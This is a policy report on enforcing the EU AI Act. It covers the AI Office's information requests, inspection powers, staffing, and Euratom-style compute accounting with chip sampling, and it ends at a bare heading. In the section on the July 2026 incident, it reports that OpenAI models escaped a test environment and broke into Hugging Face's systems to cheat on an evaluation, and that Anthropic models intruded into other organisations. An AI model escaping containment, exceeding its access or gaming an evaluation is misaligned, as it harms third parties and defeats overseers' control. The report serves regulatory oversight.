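The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in March 2026. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. He welcomed the access to weights and hosting infrastructure, the ban on tracking evaluators and the interim measures, and the final text keeps all three. He also made seven recommendations:

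| Uuk's recommendation | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on the independence and expertise of outside evaluators | Partly met |
| Interim measures during proceedings too, and expressly for models already on sale | Not met |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | No express protection |
| Clear rules for periodic penalty payments | Not met |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Not met |
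| Evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk | Left to each decision |
| Access to versions of a model with and without safety measures | Not mentioned, but possibly covered |

The Commission moved furthest on the independence of outside evaluators. Uuk had objected that the draft did not require them to declare conflicts of interest. The final text requires a declaration, and the Commission may end an expert's appointment if serious doubts arise about their independence. Uuk had wanted dismissal to be mandatory. He had also proposed that evaluators wait 12 months before taking a job with a provider, so that they would not write favourable reports in the hope of being hired. The final regulation has no such waiting period. The timing suggests Uuk's feedback had some influence, but other respondents may have made the same points.

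A periodic penalty is a payment that grows each day until a company complies. Both the Act and the implementing regulation mention such payments for model providers, but neither gives the Commission clear grounds for imposing them or sets a maximum amount. For AI systems, Article 75c, also from the Omnibus, explicitly lets the AI Office charge up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day to compel a company to answer a formal demand. For a company with 1 billion euros in annual turnover, that would be up to about 137,000 euros a day. A model provider that withholds its training logs faces only a single fine at the end of a procedure that could take years, and it might accept the fine to keep the logs secret.

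Uuk's last recommendation matters because a model's safety measures can hide abilities that the underlying model still has. He argued that evaluators need to test the model both with and without those measures. The final text does not expressly grant a right to do this, but employees usually have access to earlier versions without the measures, so the Commission could rely on its right to the same access as employees.

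Uuk was concerned with whether evaluators could find dangerous capabilities, and none of his recommendations covered training compute. The Commission also designed its access rules to help evaluators find such capabilities.

### The first requests

Sources disagree about when the AI Office first used its power to request information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

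The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. It said they had gone to more than 30 companies but did not say when, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had written about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which probably explains Mondaq's date. The requests therefore went out by 26 August, most likely on the 24th.

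One group of questions concerned safety and security. According to Mondaq, it covered the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent external evaluations, and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other group concerned copyright and the summaries of training data that providers must publish.

The figure of more than 30 companies is probably the total for both groups, although Mondaq applies it to the second group alone. According to TVN24's Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 others had received the questions on copyright and training data.

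The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Both American companies had admitted during the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are consistent with the safety questions but do not explain the copyright questions.

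Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Article 75a lets a company ignore a simple request, though any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which covers models, has no such exception, so the provider must supply the information. A provider that stayed silent because of the title would take a considerable risk.

The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models. In September, it was building its own secure test environments to avoid relying on the providers' results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

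*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report by Arab48, states that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October and that the requests did not in themselves establish any infringement. Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines could take some time. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months of the duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year.

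None of the reported questions concerned training compute, but the full questionnaires are not public, so the AI Office may have asked about it. Mätzler writes that the office expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, which normally requires an estimate of training compute. The office could ask whether a provider had made that estimate without asking for the logs behind it.

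Before the powers took effect, Christoph had suggested that the AI Office could send requests to every signatory of the code of practice to establish a routine baseline for supervision. If those requests had asked for the measured compute of each training run, the office would have begun to build a regular account of compute use. The office instead sent requests to companies with the most advanced models and to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its talks. The company in the example, whose model was well behind the frontier, could have stayed out of both groups by publishing a summary.

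## Entering premises: the inspection powers and staff the AI Office has and lacks

The AI Act gives the AI Office separate powers over AI systems and AI models, and only the powers over systems include inspections. The Office may therefore enter a company's premises to inspect its chatbot, but not to inspect the model that runs the chatbot. The records that could expose a false compute total, such as training logs and chip invoices, concern the model.

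### Powers over models and powers over systems

An AI system is the product that people use, and the model is one part of it. A chatbot, for example, combines a model with an interface, standing instructions and filters that block some answers. A company may make both the model and the system, or it may build its system on a model that another company trained.

For models, Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand information, evaluate the model and require changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists these powers and the fines, but not entry to premises. The closest equivalent is the Commission's power to demand access to hosting infrastructure for an evaluation. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it but cannot send officials in with the police.

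The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Articles 91 to 93 unchanged but added Article 75a, which gives the AI Office a right of entry for certain systems. According to the regulation's preamble, the AI Office needs the same powers as a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale comply with EU law, because it has the same role for these systems. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the member states' negotiating draft gave officials inspection powers "comparable to those found in competition law", under which the Commission searches the offices of suspected cartel members.

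The right of entry applies only to the systems that Article 75(1) places under the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists two groups:

- systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves.

The first group has exceptions, including systems in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure, and some systems that police forces or banks provide. National authorities supervise all these exceptions.

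The company with the 200-billion-parameter model would come under Article 75a if it ran its own chatbot on the model. If it only sold access to the model and other companies built the chatbots, the AI Office would have no right to enter its premises. National authorities would supervise those chatbots and could visit only the companies that made them. Officials' right to enter the model developer's premises therefore depends on which products it sells, regardless of how much compute it used for training.

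### How an inspection would work

Suppose the company does run a chatbot, and the AI Office suspects that the chatbot fails to tell people, as the Act requires, that they are talking to a machine. Article 75a, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* reproduces in full, lets the AI Office open a formal investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. The AI Office may also use its powers before opening one, on its own initiative or after a complaint.

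Before an inspection, the AI Office must inform the market surveillance authority in the member state where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the inspection takes place. If the representative is in Dublin and the engineers work in Paris, the AI Office notifies the Irish authority but may need a French judge's approval and help from French police.

National law determines whether the AI Office must get a court's permission to enter. The AI Office can also apply for permission as a precaution, in case the company refuses to cooperate. The judge checks that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do so, the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement, how serious it would be and what part the company played in it. But the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only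 the Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

Article 75a does not require the AI Office to warn the company in advance. During the inspection, it must explain the subject and purpose, the possible fines and the company's right to go to court. Its officials may:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine books, data and other material relevant to their tasks, in any medium
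- take copies
- question staff and record their answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

If anyone obstructs the officials, the national authority must help them and, where appropriate, call the police. The AI Office can also charge the company a daily penalty until it submits to the inspection.

The AI Office can inspect remotely or ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf under national law, so it doesn't have to send its own staff. It can also order a company to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance with the Act. For compute accounting, this power could be as useful as the right of entry, because a company might otherwise delete its training logs before anyone asked for them.

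### Whether a chatbot inspection can reach training records

Suppose officials inspecting the chatbot find a log showing that the company trained the underlying model on 12 trillion tokens, twice the number in its documentation. Article 75a(8) allows the AI Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The company probably could not rely on this limit, because "this Regulation" means the whole AI Act, including the duty to notify the Commission of large models.

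The preamble to the Omnibus supports this reading. Where the AI Act and the Digital Services Act both apply, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The preamble sets no similar condition for using information from a case about a system in a case about a model. The purpose limit would therefore probably not prevent the AI Office from using the log.

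The limit on what officials may look for is stricter. Article 75a allows inspections for the AI Office's tasks under the section of the Act on enforcement against AI systems, while the rules on supervising model providers are in a separate section. The AI Office therefore could not order an inspection to find out whether the company should have notified its model. Once inside, its officials may examine only material relevant to their tasks, so they could examine the training records only if these had some connection to the chatbot's compliance.

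That connection depends on which rule the AI Office is enforcing. The number of training tokens is irrelevant to whether a chatbot tells people that it is a machine. Training can matter, however, under the Act's ban, from 2 December 2026, on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A system can fall under the ban if its training makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and its safeguards are inadequate. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the data and training the model to refuse.

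Officials enforcing this ban could reasonably ask which data the company had used and how it had cleaned them. The answers might be in the same files as the token counts. They would have less reason to ask how many chips the company had used, or for how long, because those figures don't describe the safeguards.

The rules for high-risk systems will provide another connection from December 2027, since they set quality requirements for training data. They would apply, for example, to a model developer that sold its own software for sorting job applications. Again, officials would be interested in the data rather than the amount of computation.

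Competition law offers some guidance on what happens if inspectors find evidence of an infringement they were not sent to investigate. In a 1989 case brought by the chemical company Dow Benelux, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection for purposes outside the inspection order, but could open a new inquiry to check information it had found by chance. In 2015 the Court annulled two later inspections of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. The Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion before the first inspection, so the discovery was not really accidental.

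If the Court took the same approach to Article 75a, the AI Office could respond to the unexpected log by requesting information about the model under Article 91. But it could not use an inspection of the chatbot as a pretext for checking training compute.

The company might also cite Article 75(3). Under that provision, a national authority that is investigating a high-risk system but cannot get information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The company could argue that this gives the Act a separate route to information about models, which an inspection of a system should not bypass. The AI Office could reply that national authorities need this route because they do not supervise the model provider, whereas the Office supervises both the model and the chatbot.

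The AI Office has the better argument that it can copy a model's training records, at least where they bear on a system's compliance, because Article 75a lets officials copy relevant material without distinguishing between a system's records and a model's. But this power would be an unreliable way to audit compute. The AI Office would need a genuine question about a chatbot, the training records would have to be relevant to that question, and the files it was entitled to see would have to contain the useful figures.

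### Training abroad and in rented data centres

Article 75a covers premises "located in the Union of the operator concerned", so a site must be in the EU and must be the inspected company's own. Either condition can put a training run out of reach. For the company in the example, the right of entry would probably work like this:

| Where the company trained the model | Could the AI Office enter the site? |
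|---|---|
| Its own data centre in Finland | Yes, if the chatbot inspection required it |
| A hall in Finland that it leases for its own machines | Probably |
| A cloud company's data centre in Finland, with chips rented by the hour | Probably not |
| A data centre in Texas | No |

The last case is likely to be common, because nearly all the developers in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list come from outside the EU. If the company trained its model in Texas, officials could visit its Paris office and might find copies of the training logs there. They might also ask an engineer there to open files on an American server. The words "located in the Union" describe the premises, and officials may examine data in any medium, so the AI Office could argue that it may read whatever staff in the Paris office can read.

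A company could object that searching its server in Texas from a desk in Paris is still a search in Texas. It could also avoid the dispute by giving only its American staff access to its logs. The AI Office would then have to request the logs under Article 91 and rely on fines if the company refused.

Some foreign companies may have no office in the EU, only an authorised representative. Because representatives count as operators, officials could perhaps enter a representative's office. The representative could object that Article 75(1) gives the AI Office authority over only providers and certain deployers. A visit might achieve little anyway, because the compute figure in the technical documentation that a representative would normally hold is the provider's own.

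The AI Office's power to enter the premises "of" a company is hard to apply to rented chips, because a data centre that belongs to a cloud company isn't normally the premises of its customers. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance is broader. It lets authorities enter premises that a company "uses" for its business, which could include a rented data centre. But the Omnibus preamble states that the AI Office may not get around the limits in Article 75a by relying on a related general power.

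The AI Office might be able to get the Finnish authority to inspect the data centre on its behalf. The Finnish officials would act under national law and their powers from the 2019 regulation. The cloud company could argue that this was another way around Article 75a, and neither the article nor the preamble settles the point.

### Three differences from Euratom

Euratom's inspectors routinely visit nuclear sites, whether or not they suspect anything. Article 75a doesn't expressly require suspicion for an inspection either, since the AI Office can inspect before it opens an investigation. But each inspection must be necessary for the Office's tasks, and where a court has to authorise entry, the judge may ask about the grounds for suspicion. The Office would therefore find it hard to justify visiting every provider once a year just to keep its records up to date.

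Euratom inspectors also have access to every place where the safeguards require it, including somebody else's warehouse if an operator stores nuclear material there. The AI Office's right of entry depends on which company owns or occupies the premises, so a provider can place its training where that right doesn't apply by renting chips from a cloud company.

Euratom uses seals and cameras to check whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits. The AI Office can apply seals only during an inspection. Sealing a server room can keep staff from altering evidence overnight, but does not show what the machines did during the previous year. Article 75a does not provide for instruments that stay in a data centre and record its use.

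### How the Commission learned of the Hugging Face intrusion

Without routine visits or instruments on site, the AI Office has to learn of a problem before it can decide whether to inspect. An incident in July 2026 tested how it would find out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 16 July Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on it by an autonomous AI agent. Fortune's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that five days later OpenAI said in a blog post that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation.

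Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI but gave no details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. On 31 July, a day after Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems, Commission officials said both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

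Both accounts may be accurate. Benifei could have read the blog post before he heard anything from the Commission, and OpenAI could have informed the Commission shortly before publishing it. The officials did not say how long before, so the Commission may have known for several days or only a few hours, but either way it depended on OpenAI to tell it.

The Commission later decided the companies' voluntary accounts were not enough and demanded more information, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report based on Euronews. Some experts doubted the Act covered tests on models before release. A Commission representative argued that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. By 17 October, the AI Office was investigating both companies, and lawyers were contesting the Act's reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*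 (2026).

The AI Office would be even less likely to hear of an undeclared training run than of an intrusion, because an intrusion has a victim who may notice it and warn others, as Hugging Face did. When a company trains a model on chips it owns or has paid for, nobody outside the company has the same reason to report it.

### Who would do the work

Three reports from the last days of July 2026 give staff counts for the unit that supervises the most advanced models, and the counts differ too little to matter. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that drew on Politico, gives 37. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official and gives 38.

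The same official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance. If all 38 members of the safety unit worked only on inspections, there would be fewer than four for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety questions in August. The unit also has to evaluate models and deal with incidents, so inspections would take people away from other work. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, argued that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

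The unit has had trouble recruiting, according to tportal. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, ran it in the interim. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. He can rely on specialists, but checking a compute declaration on site would require engineers who can read the logs of a large training cluster, and the published staff numbers do not show how many people in the unit can do this.

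The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. Its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but gives no number. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office to help it use its new powers. The safety unit would double in size if it received all of them, but the posts are for the AI Office in general and depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In October the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

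The AI Office can recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff costs, from a company that breaks the rules for AI systems. Cost recovery would not pay for routine checks on companies that comply. Fines under Article 75c go to the EU's general budget, so the AI Office cannot use them directly to hire people.

Outside experts could provide some of the missing skills. The 60 members of the scientific panel can advise the Commission but have no right of entry. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors, or borrow investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree. It could therefore bring in specialists in computing clusters for a particular inspection without employing them permanently. Private testing bodies will carry out, at the providers' expense, any assessments that high-risk systems under the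 AI Office need before going on sale.

National authorities may be a weak point, because the AI Office has to notify them before an inspection and relies on them if a company resists. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing. Other states may have caught up since, and some may have had a working authority without reporting a contact point. But in a country without a working authority, the AI Office could have difficulty getting police help if a company refused to let its officials in.

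## Can declared compute be balanced against the compute that exists?

Euratom's inspectors arrive with the operator's accounts of its nuclear material, and they have a reason to return if the amounts do not balance. The AI Office has notifications of individual training runs but nothing to compare them with. To tell whether a run was missing, it would need to know the total computation that a company's chips performed.

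Researchers who borrow from nuclear verification usually take the IAEA as their model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, for example, compares chip registers to the IAEA's material accountancy, and power monitoring to its environmental sampling. The comparison with Euratom below is original to this report, and its ratings are judgements.

### The AI Act and Euratom, function by function

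| Function | Euratom | AI Act | Rating and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | Grams of each material | FLOP of training compute | Partial: the counting rules cover only training |
| Opening inventory | Measured stock at each site | None | Absent: nobody has to report chips or data centres |
| Reporting of changes | Monthly, for each material balance area | When a model meets the threshold | Partial: later changes to a model's total may go unreported |
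| Closing of the balance | Yearly stocktaking, compared with the books | None | Absent: the AI Office has no total to compare with the notifications |
| Independent measurement | Receivers remeasure shipments and inspectors check stocks | None | Absent: only the provider measures training compute |
| Inspection | Routine visits wherever safeguards require them | Model evaluations, and entry to premises for some AI systems | Partial: no right to enter a site to check training compute |
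| Conclusion | Whether anyone has diverted material | Whether a model poses systemic risk and its provider complies | Partial: covers one model at a time, never a company's total compute |
| Sanction | From a warning to withdrawal of the material | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and removal from the market | Present, but only against providers |

The rating for the unit of account could be higher, since the Commission's guidelines explain in some detail what a provider must count. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the Commission has said it may change its approach, so the unit may not last. Accounts kept in FLOP would be hard to continue if the Commission moved to benchmarks or user numbers.

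The inventory is missing by choice, not technical necessity. Heim and Koessler note that the US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters as well as large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. With a list of clusters, a regulator could at least have tried to balance declared compute against the compute that exists.

### One year's balance for 100,000 chips

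For a company's chips, the equivalent of Euratom's material balance would compare what they could have done with what the company says they did:

capacity × time × utilisation = declared training + other training + running models + idle time + unexplained remainder

The left side applies the hardware-based formula for a single training run to all of the company's chips over a whole year. This gives the compute the chips would have performed if they had run without a break, and the entry for idle time subtracts the hours when they had no work. The unexplained remainder corresponds to Euratom's "material unaccounted for".

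Take an invented company with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × (3.15 × 10^7) × 0.4 ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

That is enough for about 126 training runs at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company's account might look like this:

| Entry | Amount (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Capacity × time × utilisation | 126.1 |
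| Declared training (notified runs) | −38.0 |
| Other training and experiments | −24.0 |
| Running models for customers | −50.0 |
| Idle time | −12.6 |
| Unexplained remainder | 1.5 |

The company has explained almost 99% of its computing. Even 1% of the total would be 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a notifiable run, and the unexplained remainder here could contain the whole training run of the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections. But there may be no hidden run, because the account would also balance if the true utilisation was about 39.5% instead of 40%.

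### How accurate the entries would have to be

By the earlier calculation, a missing 10^25 FLOP would be detectable only if the standard deviation were no more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 0.24% of this company's total for the year. If utilisation were the only source of error, the company would have to know it to within a tenth of a percentage point.

The accuracy required depends on the size of the stock of chips and on the threshold. The figures below assume the same chips and the same 40% utilisation:

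| Number of chips | Largest standard deviation, threshold 10^25 FLOP | Largest standard deviation, threshold 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.024% | 0.24% |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would let the balance tolerate ten times as much unexplained compute, but it would leave out runs that providers must notify today. If 1% of the compute at the company with 100,000 chips were unexplained, that would be about an eighth of the smallest notifiable run.

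More frequent balances would also help. In one month the 100,000 chips could perform about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP that started and finished within the month would be detectable if the standard deviation was below 2.9%. A developer who wanted to hide the run could use fewer chips and spread it over the year. The monthly remainders would then be small, and inspectors would have to notice that they all had the same sign.

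The Commission's present rules allow far too much error for either a monthly or a yearly balance. For declared training of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, the permitted error of 30% is 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP, equal to more than eleven runs at the threshold. Errors in separate notifications might partly cancel out, but not if the company made the same mistake in all of them. A usable balance would require measuring each run's total compute after it finishes.

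Both sides of the account must also count the same operations. The guidelines exclude the recalculation of intermediate results from the declared total. If every declared run had used such recalculation, the chips would have performed about 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the 3.8 × 10^26 that the company declared. An inspector comparing the hardware figure with the notifications would then find a gap equal to almost thirteen runs at the threshold, even though the company had declared its compute correctly.

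A dishonest company would probably try to hide a run inside a legitimate entry. In the example, a company could hide 10^25 FLOP by overstating the computation used to serve customers by just 2%. In a nuclear account, the receiver of a shipment would contradict an inflated figure. A chatbot may have millions of users, but none of them can contradict the company's figure because they don't know how many operations went into an answer.

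### Estimating what the chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in the most detail. It uses "compute accounting" to mean checking how much AI compute an organisation used and whether its declared uses explain a high fraction of it. The paper considers an international agreement between rival states, which might put far more resources into cheating than a company would, so some of its precautions would be excessive for the EU. It is a working paper and has not been formally peer reviewed.

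The central difficulty is that nobody can simply read off how fast a chip is computing. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming, although training commonly reaches about 50%. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput also varied by 1–2% with the time of day. For 100,000 chips over a year, an error of that size would amount to 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors could not apply a single morning reading to the whole year.

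One of the paper's three methods avoids the problem on the left side of the balance by counting chip-hours instead of FLOP. The company in the example has 876 million chip-hours a year, and an electricity meter on each server would show which of those hours were active. Data centres already bill customers by the chip-hour. Uncertainty remains because the inspector still has to decide how many chip-hours a declared run should have taken.

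The run of 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example took 10 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. An inspector who believed that a well-run cluster achieves 50% would accept only 8 million of them, leaving 2 million unexplained even though the company had declared everything. If the inspector instead assumed 40% and the company secretly achieved 50%, the company would finish the run in 8 million chip-hours and have 2 million left over, enough for 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work.

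Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high utilisation, so that a company can't hide compute by running its chips more efficiently than the inspectors expect. Honest but inefficient companies would then raise false alarms, and inspectors might have to help them become more efficient. Accepting those false alarms seems right if a gap between declared and estimated compute leads only to questions, but not if it leads straight to a fine.

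Inspectors could also estimate compute from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That rate varies with the type of operation and the chip's speed and temperature. The same energy reading might also fit either one amount of training or a different amount of work for customers, so the company could pick the explanation that suited it. The method works better for serving customers than for training, because a model that is only answering questions does not normally recalculate intermediate results.

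Inspectors could also check whether power use or data traffic over time matches what they would expect from the declared task. A hidden training run might look quite different from a chatbot answering questions. But a company might be able to compress its declared work into fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern, and the paper leaves open how easy this would be.

None of these methods has a published error rate to compare with the 0.24% in the example. Baker and colleagues warn that "significant error bars may remain" in estimates of the best achievable utilisation. At present, a yearly balance of a large company's chips could probably reveal that a big part of its computing was missing, but not that a single run at the current threshold was missing.

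If a remainder looks suspicious, they suggest asking questions first, as Euratom does, then investigating the site more closely and, in an extreme case, shutting it down temporarily.

### Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

Chips are in some respects easier to account for than nuclear material. A chip is a solid object with a serial number, so an inspector can count chips without the weighing and sampling errors that affect measurements of plutonium powder. Compute is also easier to account for than the other ingredients of AI. Baker and colleagues describe advanced chips as relatively specialised, with a large physical footprint, whereas a dataset or an algorithm fits on a disk.

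Mauricio Baker, that paper's lead author, had compared nuclear and AI verification more broadly two years earlier in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). He points out that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, while uranium comes from many more sources. In both fields, the same equipment has peaceful and dangerous uses, and inspectors must work near commercial secrets without learning them.

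The analogy with nuclear material accounting is weakest when declared amounts have to be balanced against a physical inventory, because no stock of FLOP remains to be remeasured. Used reactor fuel also differs in composition from fresh fuel, which provides evidence of how it was used. Without records, a chip used to train a model for a year looks the same as one used to simulate the weather.

Chip use also has no equivalent of the enrichment levels that separate ordinary reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium. A company can train a model on its chips overnight and serve customers with them in the morning. A company's chip count therefore gives an upper limit on its training, and that limit is far above any single run. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform a run at the threshold in less than three days.

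Hidden chips are also harder to find than hidden nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border will not pick them up. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of uranium enrichment in dust from a building, but Baker knows of no obvious counterpart for AI. And when a company computes on its own premises, no bank, carrier or broker has records that could be checked against the company's.

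### Shavit's alternative: sample the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find hidden training runs without closing a balance. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) Chips would keep records of what they had trained, and inspectors would read the records of a random sample. The procedure has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory into storage. It also saves a short digital fingerprint of the copy, which the owner cannot alter.
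2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each serial number, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer produces the transcript behind each fingerprint. The inspectors rerun short stretches of the training to see whether it leads to the recorded state.

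The rerun happens on a separate set of computers that both sides trust, so the inspectors never see the developer's data. They can work out the training compute from a genuine transcript and check what kind of data the developer used.

Sampling works because a large run has to use many chips or use them for a long time. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips spreads a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year to hide it. At full speed, the run needs about 314 chips, or 0.3% of the stock. A randomly chosen chip has about a 99.7% chance of not being used in the run, but the chance that none of 770 chips chosen during the year was used in it is only about 10%. Shavit's table gives 771 samples a year, roughly 63 a month, for a 90% chance of detection. The assumption of full speed is cautious, because at lower speeds the run would need more chips and be easier to detect.

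A fingerprint from early in a run doesn't show that the run later crossed the threshold, so Shavit's guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the target size. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to set the target at half that, which by his formula raises the sample to about 1,500 chips a year. He assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so two inspectors could cover the whole company without knowing its utilisation to a tenth of a percentage point.

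Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to both the number of chips and their speed, so enforcing a fixed threshold takes more inspectors as hardware improves. Raising the threshold as the largest runs grow would keep the work manageable.

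These figures cover only inspection and assume that the rest of the system works. The least certain part of the system is the proof that a transcript is genuine. Shavit builds on proof of learning, a technique that other researchers designed to show who had trained a model. Later researchers found ways to fool it. Shavit's version has to be more robust because a cheater knows the true transcript and might be willing to use more computation on a forgery than on the original run. He defines the problem mathematically but leaves the solution to future research.

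Another weakness is that the same chips are used for climate models and other scientific work. Shavit found no simple way to distinguish such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features, and regulators may not be able to find them. Training runs small enough to use only these unmonitored chips could escape detection.

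A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each below the threshold. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random values that inspectors can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simpler register, in which data-centre operators record only the type, project and size of each job. It warns that a cheat could split one job into several and could probably falsify the register, because nobody would rerun the work. The AI Office could introduce this register more easily than Shavit's system, but should expect it to catch mistakes more reliably than deliberate misreporting.

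### What researchers have changed since 2023

Baker and colleagues keep Shavit's idea of rerunning parts of the training, but they consider sensors and network devices outside the chip as well as records inside it. Operators could add these devices to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that both approaches could be circumvented until engineers improve them substantially.

Measures that rely on people are closer to being ready. A large AI project usually involves hundreds of employees, and many of them would have to keep quiet about a hidden run. Even an employee who didn't know about the run might notice that a declaration contradicted their work. A company could make exposure less likely by telling each employee as little as possible, so these measures can't guarantee detection. They still suit the AI Office, which has no sensors but already has a channel for whistleblowers.

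*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a much harsher rule for the remainder. Inspectors would continuously verify all chip use at declared sites, and operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use the inspectors could not verify well enough. Checking that a chip is off is easier than verifying its use, since it cannot work without power, cooling and a server. But the draft is meant to enforce a ban on large training runs. The AI Act contains no such ban, so a company would not break it merely by failing to explain 1% of its computing.

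### What Baker learned from nuclear inspections

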